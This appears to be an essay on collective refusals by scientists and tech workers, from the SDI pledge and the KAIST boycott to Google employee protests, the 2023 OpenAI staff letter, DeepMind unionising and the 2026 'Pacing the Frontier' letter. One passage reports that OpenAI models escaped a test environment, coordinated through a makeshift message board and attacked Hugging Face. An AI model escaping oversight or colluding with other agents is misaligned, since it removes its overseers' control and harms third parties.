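SDI had plenty of applicants. In October 1985, James Ionson, who ran its programme for universities and small businesses, said he had received more than 3,000 proposals, each representing about three researchers. That is roughly 9,000 people, compared with the 6,500 who had signed the pledge by May 1986. If a programme needs 1,000 researchers and 10,000 are qualified, it can still choose from 4,000 after 60 percent refuse. More than 90 percent would have to refuse to leave it short of staff.

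Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had even less freedom to join. They usually couldn't choose who paid for their work, so for some of them the pledge would have meant promising to resign. Organisers gave them a weaker option that they could support without leaving their jobs, an open letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 1,600 had signed by June 1986, many of them working on SDI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. By October, more than 2,000 had signed.

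The academic pledge also asked people to refuse SDI grants, which even those who opposed building the system might have seen no reason to do. In a 1986 survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, 54 percent called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 percent disagreed, but 77 percent favoured basic laboratory research on it.

SDI officials replied that only a small share of scientists and engineers had signed, and that very little of the research was basic anyway. About 90 scientists formed a group to support the programme. The defence official Donald Hicks told a Senate committee that he didn't want to fund even basic research by people who spoke out against the Pentagon's aims. Signatories who needed other military grants therefore risked losing them.

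John Kogut, who helped start the Illinois petition, hoped that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reconsider and scrap it. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but spending continued to rise for several years. The budget deficit, arms control and technical doubts also worked against the programme, so it's hard to say how much the pledge contributed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Clinton administration replaced SDI with a smaller missile defence programme in 1993.

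Some organisers at Cornell originally wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. A Cornell vice-president believed they backed down because judging research on political and moral grounds would have set a dangerous precedent. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, similarly finds that the scientists challenged military research at universities while presenting themselves in ways that fitted existing institutions. Like the scientists at Asilomar, they wanted to preserve researchers' freedom to choose their own work, including, at Cornell, the freedom of colleagues who wanted SDI money.

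### The KAIST boycott, 2018

In February 2018, KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media reported that the centre would work on AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed drones. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, wrote to the university in early March asking for assurances and got no answer.

On April 4, Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. Fortune (2018) lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, among them. The researchers would not visit the university, host its staff or join its research until its president promised not to develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* reports that the university replied within hours that it had no plans to develop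 such weapons. Walsh told Times Higher Education, in *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, that the reply left "some questions unanswered", and he consulted the other signatories. They ended the boycott on April 9, according to Conn (2018), *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*.

The boycott of KAIST won a public assurance within hours, after a month of private requests had failed to get one. It barely needed a cascade, because the signatories worked elsewhere and risked only some future collaborations, whereas KAIST's international reputation was at stake. A single official could also meet their demand by making a statement.

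It's less clear whether the boycott changed any research. KAIST denied ever having intended to build such weapons, in which case it promised not to do something that nobody was planning. If it did have such plans, the signatories had no way to check that it had dropped them. The promise didn't require KAIST to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha. It also left room for highly automated weapons, since their makers can still maintain that a human has meaningful control.

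### Mirror life, 2024–26

Biologists can already make mirror-image versions of some biological molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A complete mirror bacterium would be far more dangerous. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe. Several of the scientists had previously wanted to create mirror bacteria themselves, according to JCVI, an American genomics institute. At a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in *Think Global Health* that spring that, as far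 as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

Researchers gave up little by joining the refusal. Nobody is likely to be able to make mirror life for another 10 to 30 years, and they could continue to study mirror molecules. Public funders had supported efforts to build it until recently. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Since the warning, several American funders have said they will not pay for such work. The main British research funder has gone less far, listing mirror biology among the topics with a risk of misuse.

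The proposal for a conditional pledge by AI researchers is modeled on this case, which it describes as a moratorium, but no binding moratorium exists. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium. In February 2026, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted one, even for research that directly aims to create mirror life.

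Scientists disagree more about research that would bring mirror life closer without creating it. A mirror ribosome, the mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to build proteins, would be a big step towards a mirror bacterium. It could also make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce. Fady would rather nobody built one, while others see it as a valuable manufacturing tool. The agreement is therefore firmer about mirror bacteria, which nobody can make or sell, than about a ribosome that could soon be worth money.

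Compliance rests mostly on trust and on what funders know. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that there were still no known groups trying to create mirror organisms in July 2026. This does not rule out a secret project. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that there may now be a way to detect mirror life itself. However, detecting an organism is of limited use for preventing anyone from making it.

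Scientists have so far kept to their refusal to create mirror life, but they have not yet been seriously tempted to break it. The United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, putting it within reach of more people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that voluntary commitments by scientists and funders could lead to stronger action by governments. Governments have not yet taken that action, and in November 2026 *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) was still explaining the basic facts to officials.

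### Which conditions helped?

The table compares the attempts on the conditions that the threshold models suggest should matter.

| Attempt | Whose cooperation it needed | Cost of joining | Could others see a breach? | Institutional backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Every capable laboratory outside the dictatorships | Possible loss of a major discovery | Yes, in print | Little |
| Fission, 1940 | American journals and physicists | Delayed credit | Yes, in print | Journal editors |
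| Recombinant DNA | A small field | Months of delay | Often, through colleagues | National Academy of Sciences, then NIH |
| SDI | Thousands of physicists and engineers | From nothing to a laboratory's funding | Partly, through grants | None, since the funder was the target |
| KAIST | One university | Some future collaborations | Hardly | None |
| Mirror life | A few groups, for now | A distant ambition | Partly, through funders | Several funders |

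Only a few laboratories could do the crucial experiments in 1939, but one of them still ended the plan. Whether a refusal succeeds depends on what people lose by joining as well as on the size of the field. In the model of uncertain success described earlier, a refusal can succeed only if the share of people it needs is at most 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is what a person loses by joining and *b* is the benefit that goes only to those who join. If *c* is a twentieth of *b*, the refusal can succeed even when it needs 95 percent of the field, but that limit falls to 50 percent if *c* is half of *b*.

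Keeping a secret or preventing a dangerous organism requires nearly everyone to cooperate, because one defector can undo the effort. By this reasoning, such refusals should last only while scientists give up little by joining. Breit reduced the sacrifice by protecting physicists' claims to their discoveries, and the biologists reduced it by asking for a short pause. Keeping the mirror life agreement will require more sacrifice as the technology gets closer.

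Visibility helped most when others could see a defection before it did harm. Everyone could see Joliot's defection, but only because he had already published the secret. Breit's committee saw papers before they were published, and a funder can turn down a project before it starts. These institutions also reduced the number of people who had to agree. The SDI campaigners had no such institution to help them, because they were refusing the funder itself.

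Narrow demands were easier to accept and to end. The biologists named two kinds of experiment and a meeting where they would reconsider, and the KAIST signatories said exactly what would satisfy them. The SDI pledge, by contrast, covered any project funded by SDI, even research on semiconductor crystals that its author would have wanted to do anyway.

A less encouraging explanation is that refusals succeed when little depends on them. KAIST may never have planned to build autonomous weapons, the recombinant DNA experiments were much safer than people feared, and nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in 2024. But in 1939 and 1985, the scientists who refused faced rivals who wanted the result immediately or a government determined to pay for it. The secrecy of 1940 is the best counterexample because it kept something valuable from a dangerous enemy, but it served a country's interests in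 a war and did not require anyone to stop working. Other attempts may also have failed too early to leave a record.

Researchers at frontier AI companies resemble the engineers who wanted SDI grants more than they resemble the mirror biologists. Their work pays well now, outsiders can't see most of it, and the institution that funds it is the employer they would be defying. They could still copy Breit and the biologists by choosing a narrow kind of work to refuse, setting a date to reconsider, and finding an institution outside the companies to back them.

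## What happened when tech workers refused?

Tech workers who refuse have to defy their own employer, whereas the physicists who boycotted Star Wars and the researchers who boycotted KAIST mostly worked for someone else. Workers at Google won in 2018, then lost in 2024 and 2026. The industry came closest to a complete threshold cascade in 2023, when almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. They wanted their former chief executive reinstated and had no objection to the work.

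### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google joined it in 2017 under a contract reportedly worth about $9 million, and the public found out in March 2018.

A small group of Google engineers had already refused military work on a different project. Early in 2018, they declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's computers physically separate from other networks. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature, according to one source in Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Another source said the engineers succeeded in reducing its scope. Engadget's *Google staff reportedly refused to work on government security tool* (2018) reports that people at Google came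 to call them the "Group of Nine".

Nine people could matter because other work depended on theirs. Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, lacked permission to handle sensitive government data. According to the version of the story in Gulf Times, without the air gap Google might struggle to win any part of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth at least $10 billion.

The protest against Maven itself was much larger. Employees signed an internal petition asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. According to Fortune (2018), the petition had more than 3,000 signatures in April, and about a dozen employees were resigning by mid-May. By then it had nearly 4,000 signatures. Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) called these the first known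 mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

The signers also appealed to Google's self-interest, warning that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*). Even managers who saw nothing wrong with analysing drone footage could worry about recruitment.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time. Roughly one in 20 signed the petition, and one in 7,000 resigned.

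Google gave in anyway. On June 1, 2018, the head of its cloud division told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. This was less than the petition had asked for, since Google kept working on Maven until then. A week later, Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but would still do other work for the military.

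In October, Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI. It said that the contract might conflict with the new principles and that Google lacked some of the required security certifications. Turner attributes the withdrawal to the principles. If the missing air gap also contributed, the nine engineers helped keep Google out of a contract about a thousand times the size of Maven.

The Pentagon official Michael Brown later said that protesters had caught Google's managers "flat-footed". He also said that Google employed more military veterans and relatives of veterans than protesters, according to Fortune (2021). He may well be right, but the protesters only needed managers to think that keeping a small contract would cause more trouble than it was worth. Managers couldn't know how many of the 4,000 signers would resign after the first dozen did.

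### Who did the work instead

The Pentagon continued Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company with no objection to military work, took over a large part of it and developed the software now called the Maven Smart System. In 2024 the Pentagon agreed to pay up to $480 million for the software, and in 2025 it raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. The United States has reportedly used Maven to select targets in its war with Iran.

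The refusal therefore took Google out of Project Maven without ending it. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the project, but there is no good public estimate of how long.

Google's decision to drop Maven had a longer effect on how the Pentagon saw the company. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that the decision, made eight years earlier, still made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google. Turner cites the report as evidence that fear of Google backing out again helped delay its talks with the Pentagon. The risk of another withdrawal makes a supplier less valuable to its customer, even if the supplier never withdraws again.

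Meanwhile, Google moved back towards military work. It pursued the contract that replaced JEDI and won a share of it in 2022, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. By 2024 it was selling the government an air-gapped cloud for top secret data, the kind of product the Group of Nine had refused to build. On February 4, 2025, the company removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind.

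Hassabis told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner says Google now asks whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its harms. He objects that a principle should rule things out in advance, so that people can't talk themselves out of it later. In 2018, employees had won a promise that management could rewrite without asking them. To keep it, they would have needed a credible threat to protest again whenever Google tried to change it, and by 2025 that threat was much weaker.

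### Project Nimbus and the firings of 2024

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the terms barred the companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google would therefore have had to break the contract to stop Nimbus early, whereas it could let Maven lapse.

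The two sides also disagreed about what Nimbus was for, whereas nobody disputed that Maven's customer was the Pentagon. Google told Time magazine that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. Biddle reports that it supplies advanced AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

Employees of both companies campaigned against Nimbus for years under the name No Tech for Apartheid. On April 16, 2024, some of them occupied Google offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of Google's cloud division, and police arrested nine people. The contract continued despite the protests, and Google fired 28 employees the day after the sit-ins. The campaign counted about 50 firings in total and said that some of those fired had not taken part.

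In the threshold model, firings like these make joining a protest riskier, and if Google did dismiss bystanders, they also make it riskier to stand near one. About 200 DeepMind employees still signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to drop its military contracts, but signing a letter is much safer than joining a sit-in.

The size of the contract probably mattered as much as its terms. Suppose every employee who leaves over a contract costs Google $500,000 in recruitment and delay. Eighteen departures would cancel out a $9 million contract like Maven, but it would take 2,400 to cancel out Nimbus. The real number for Nimbus is lower, because Google shares the contract with Amazon and revenue isn't profit, but a dozen resignations would still be a minor expense.

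Microsoft's employees had some success against a similar target. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off certain services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft, which had also fired protesters, credited the newspaper's reporting for its decision. Its terms of service banned mass surveillance, so managers could cut off those services without ending the whole relationship.

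### The 2026 letter

Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Google had not yet signed.

Turner thought that petitions, sit-ins and strikes would not stop it. He guessed that Google wouldn't care if 100 randomly chosen research engineers resigned, but would care a great deal if ten people who were hard to replace did, or even just Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its work on the Gemini models. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

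Turner's method shows how people organise when their employer discourages it. He posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging colleagues to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He then wrote to them privately about a petition asking Dean to stop the deal. The New York Times initially reported more than 100 signatures, a count repeated in Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*, and Turner says the petition reached about 250 within a day or two. Several senior employees also told him that they would take a firm stand if Dean did, which was a small-scale conditional pledge with a threshold of one.

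Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the Pentagon's doubts about Google. As far as Turner could tell, Dean never threatened to resign. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight, and Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. Turner never heard their assessment.

In late April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers argued that nothing less could guarantee that Google stayed out of inhumane uses of AI. Google signed the Pentagon deal within days. Turner learned of it late at night from a Signal group.

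The agreement says that Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but those words don't bind the Pentagon. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a lawyer's view that Google must also remove technical safeguards that get in the way of lawful government use. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

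The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, or about half a percent of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees, compared with almost 5 percent in 2018. Managers could also use the 2018 resignation rate to estimate how many signers would quit. If people who signed in 2026 resigned at the same rate, a letter with 600 names would lead to two resignations.

Turner resigned, as did Sofia Liguori, the engineer who had staged a sick-out. The BBC reported that other DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Dean left in August, and Turner welcomed this as Dean honouring his pledge, although nothing public connects the departure to the deal. Hassabis's exit as chief executive had also become public by August. Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO*, links that exit to low morale,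 departing staff and delayed models, so the year's departures from DeepMind are poor evidence of a refusal over military work.

Google stopped bidding for one drone contract after an ethics review. Turner takes this as a sign that the company can still reject a project that is obviously a weapon. The classified deal makes such objections less likely, because Google won't know what the military is using Gemini for.

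Google also had much more to gain than in 2018. The Pentagon's 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and its 2027 request included $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group, according to The Next Web. If Google had refused alone, it would have risked the same treatment as Anthropic, and its competitors would have gotten the work. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google.

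OpenAI's staff and customers got slightly further. Some employees objected to the company's own Pentagon deal, at least one senior employee resigned over it, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Nolan's sources thought Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's but had attracted less attention, even inside Google.

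### Why tech workers lost leverage

Before 2022, a software engineer who disliked a project could usually find another job quickly. Employers competed for staff with high pay and perks, and often by living up to the values their employees expected. In an interview with Blanc (2026), *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, the organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine say higher interest rates then made companies less willing to spend on staff. Many employers also moved to the right politically, partly in reaction to unrest among their employees, and Tan says they singled out AI ethics and content moderation teams for layoffs. Google alone cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023. Redwine thinks organising reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, before concern about AI revived it.

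Layoffs can suppress a refusal even among people who keep their jobs, because each person has more to lose by joining and expects fewer colleagues to join. In the model of uncertain success described earlier, suppose layoffs increase what each person loses by joining from a fifth to three fifths of the joiners' private benefit. A refusal that needs 80 percent of the staff could succeed before the layoffs, but afterwards a refusal could succeed only if it needed 40 percent or less.

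Google also made it harder for employees to find out what their colleagues thought. Laura Nolan, who resigned from the company over Maven, said it afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said in May 2026 that many staff didn't know about the Pentagon deal and that some hadn't heard of the letter against it. An employee who would sign a letter once 500 others had won't sign one with 600 signatures if she doesn't know it exists.

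Tan doubts that strikes work well in tech even when people join them. Technical staff at the New York Times went on strike around the 2024 presidential election, when they expected the newspaper to need them most. Participation was high, but nothing major broke. Much tech work goes into future products, so stopping it doesn't hurt this month's profits.

That is a serious weakness if the strikers want a company to drop a contract for a model it has already built, but it matters less if they want to delay the next model.

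The loss of leverage has been uneven. The law professor Kate Andrias argues that engineers who build generative AI are still expensive to hire and hard to replace (Andrias, 2026, *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too*). DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, but Google as a whole has been encouraging people to leave. Since June 2026 it has offered voluntary exit packages in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan*). An unhappy employee who takes a package loses less by leaving, but she probably leaves quietly, and her former colleagues have one less person to join them in refusing.

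### OpenAI, November 2023

In the middle of this downturn, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign. The nonprofit board that controlled the company had dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it but giving few details.

| Date | What happened | Employees involved |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, November 17 | The board dismisses Altman. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quits, and three senior researchers follow | 4 resignations |
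| Sunday night, November 19 | The board appoints an outsider as interim chief executive. Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab | |
| Monday morning, November 20 | A letter from staff to the board becomes public | 505 signatures |
| Monday evening | Signatures keep arriving | More than 700 of about 770 |
| Late Tuesday, November 21 | OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return | |

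The signers said they might resign and join Microsoft unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They got most of what they asked for. Altman returned as chief executive, Brockman came back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

About two thirds of the staff had signed when the letter appeared, and more than 90 percent had by that night. Four circumstances help explain why almost everyone signed.

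Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had removed most of the risk for the signers. They wrote that it had assured them it had jobs for every OpenAI employee, and its chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. By contrast, someone who resigns over a military contract usually has to look for work alone.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign. An investor was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year. The sale would probably collapse if Altman and the leading researchers left for good.

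The most senior people signed early. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, was at the top of the list. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, but he signed too and said publicly that he regretted his vote. A junior employee reading the list could see that her managers wouldn't punish her for signing.

Finally, people with very different views could support the demand. Employees could sign out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's silence, fear for the company or concern for their shares. They didn't have to agree about the dangers of AI, and the board could satisfy them with a single decision.

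Here is how the choice would have looked to an employee who cared only about her job, her shares and her colleagues' opinion of her:

| | Altman returns | The board holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| She signs | Keeps her job and valuable shares | Has a job at Microsoft |
| She doesn't sign | Keeps the same job and shares, but colleagues may resent her | Works at a company that has lost most of its staff, with shares worth much less |

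Signing is at least as good for her in both columns, so she doesn't need to know how many others will sign. Her threshold is close to zero. By Monday, joining carried little risk even if others stayed out, so this was not much of an assurance game. Most people who consider refusing dangerous work face the opposite incentives. A successful refusal might lower the value of their shares, and the companies most eager to hire them would want them to do similar work.

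Such a high count is also weaker evidence of private opinion than it seems. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that longtime employees with a lot of money at stake had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night, urging them to sign. One employee described pressure to sign and said that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft. People who hadn't signed became more conspicuous as the count rose. Each was one of 265 when 505 of 770 people had signed, and one of 30 when 740 had. Preference falsification can inflate a cascade at this stage, just as it can keep one from starting.

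The signers also never had to carry out their threat. Only a handful of people had resigned by the time Altman returned, so nobody knows how many of the 700 would have left. The board had to guess, and even if half were bluffing, it would have lost more than 350 people.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive so that it could put the public's interest ahead of the company's. The directors said little about why they used that power, and they may have used it badly. But the staff showed that a mass threat to leave can defeat the people whose job is to restrain a company. An organiser who wants employees to be able to stop dangerous work has to accept that they could use the same threat to protect it.

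### The union at DeepMind

DeepMind's staff in London are trying to make refusal safer by unionising, without the job offers from a rich company that all of OpenAI's employees had. Members of the Communication Workers Union there voted in the spring of 2026 to seek recognition, with 98 percent in favour. Recognition would let the union negotiate on behalf of the whole office, which has about 1,200 staff by Steinhorn's count. DeepMind pointed out that employees in general had not voted. The 98 percent covers only people who had already joined the union, so it is a poor guide to how many people in the office want one.

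The members want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore the weapons pledge it dropped in 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that they also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The union said the wider campaign would include "research strikes", in which employees stop working on core products such as Gemini.

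On May 19, DeepMind rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained that the talks were to last 20 working days unless both sides extended them, after which the unions could seek recognition through a legal process. The unions did so in November. The same month, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices under a new access law, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

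The vote had not yet taken place when Steinhorn wrote on December 1. The union needs more votes for recognition than against it, and its organisers hope that more than half of the office will take part. If 601 people voted, 301 could win recognition for all 1,200. Unlike the OpenAI letter, a secret ballot doesn't reveal who held out. It would also let everyone see how many colleagues support the union without exposing any of them to retaliation.

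The organisers stay anonymous. They told Steinhorn they were partly inspired by a Serbian student movement with no public leaders. Google fired the people at the sit-ins, but it can't easily fire organisers it can't identify. Anonymous organisers are also harder to follow, and the ballot partly solves this by giving hesitant employees a number to respond to instead of a person.

Union recognition would not guarantee DeepMind staff a right to refuse projects. A spokesperson said the request DeepMind turned down in May was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). Management still wants to limit negotiations to such matters.

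Even if the union won that right, it would help some employees more than others. An engineer whose manager asked her to build a targeting tool could say no and keep her job. Liguori never had such a task to turn down. She worked on making electricity grids more efficient, which she came to describe to Breese as "building the nice face of the devil". A researcher who improves Gemini has a similar problem, because the military and everyone else use the same underlying models. To keep her work out of weapons, she would have to refuse to work on Gemini at all, which is much closer to a strike than to turning down a project.

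In the United States, only 3.7 percent of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, according to figures Steinhorn cites. A DeepMind employee told her that some staff at Anthropic are becoming more open to unionising, partly because they worry about power becoming too concentrated. The DeepMind employees want to organise soon, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable too.

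## How far did the 2026 protests inside AI companies go?

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in the summer of 2026 asking for the means to slow AI development. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, and several colleagues who stayed in their jobs publicly agreed with him. The protests seem to have influenced what the companies lobbied for, but no wave of resignations followed.

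### The July letter

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that the escaped agents coordinated through a makeshift message board. About a week later, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter with more than 1,000 signatures. Collecting them probably took longer than a week, so the attack may have helped the letter spread without inspiring it. The signers mainly worried that AI systems would soon automate AI research and then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control.

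*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. It didn't ask any company to slow down, and its signers didn't promise to do anything themselves. They argued that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders signed the letter. So did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed it as companies. xAI was the one conspicuous absence, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

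Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore didn't have to defy their managers to sign. Even so, almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous, perhaps because some signed before they knew what their employer would say.

The number of signatures rose from 1,134 to 1,224 in about a day, and Nolan put it above 1,300 on September 9. Roughly seven in eight of those signatures date from the launch or earlier. If the signatures spread in a cascade, most of it happened in private before the public saw the letter. Alternatively, the organisers may simply have asked everyone they expected to agree. Mowshowitz thought they had concentrated on senior people.

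### What share of the staff signed?

On July 28, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated the share of employees who had signed at each of the three companies with the most signatures. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

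LinkedIn counts everyone who lists a company as their employer, including recruiters, lawyers, salespeople and former staff who haven't updated their profiles, but it misses staff with no profile. If half of the people listed at Anthropic do technical work, and all the signers are among them, the share of technical staff who signed is closer to 20 percent.

Google's figure is the least certain. Several signers gave their employer simply as Google, whose parent company has roughly 190,000 employees, and 199 signers are about 0.1 percent of that total. Trask's count could also include stray mentions in the comments, because it came from searching the letter's web page for each company's name.

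Anthropic probably did have a larger share of signers than OpenAI. For OpenAI to match Anthropic's 9.8 percent, its true headcount would have to be about 3,600, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure. But the higher share doesn't mean that Anthropic's staff are more willing to stop work. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and its staff could see their chief executive's name on the list.

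About five times as many Google employees, compared with the 199 who signed the other letter, signed the letter against classified military work that spring, even though their managers wanted the contract. The organisers of the two letters may have approached different groups of employees, so the difference doesn't establish which danger worries Google's staff more. But it suggests that 199 is a poor measure of how many of them are willing to sign a protest letter.

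### Asking for the option to slow down

Mowshowitz called the letter the most important in years and attributed the number of signatures to its wording. The signers asked only for preparations for a slowdown. They wrote of "pacing" AI, a milder word than "pause" or "shutdown", and didn't spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be.

People with very different views could therefore sign. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

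Each of these choices lowered the number of colleagues a person would want beside her before signing.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, thought the signers had given up too much for this breadth. He approved of their admission that AI might outpace human control and that society might need to buy time, but he called the letter "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. The engineers would not start a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

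Soares most sharply criticized the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that the public would think of models breaking into other companies' computers, while many signers meant AI replacing humanity. He also doubted that the letter's "security measures" and "oversight" could restrain a superintelligent system. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but thought it was worth it to get so many important people to sign.

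They disagree partly because they want different things from a letter. A broad letter can show a government that concern about AI is respectable, but it does less to show employees which of their colleagues would stop work. Suppose a researcher thinks each colleague has a 20 percent chance of being willing to join a stoppage, and that willing colleagues are twice as likely as others to sign a mild letter. Seeing a colleague's signature then raises her estimate for that colleague to 33 percent. If the letter instead committed its signers to stop work, and willing colleagues were 20 times as likely as others to sign it, a signature would raise her estimate to 83 percent. Far fewer people would sign the second letter, but she would learn more from each signature.

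Some signers were uneasy about their own work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who was apparently still looking for big improvements in training, wrote that he used to wish it was easier to find them, but that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than its best public one. That was a month after the company endorsed the letter and its chief scientist signed it. Neither had broken a promise, because the signers had asked only for the tools needed to slow down.

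### Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X on September 8. He had been there for only four months, and his shares would have vested after six, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Anthropic went public in November, around when he would have received them. Coxon gave up a lot to leave, though he still had a financial interest in the industry because he kept his shares in OpenAI.

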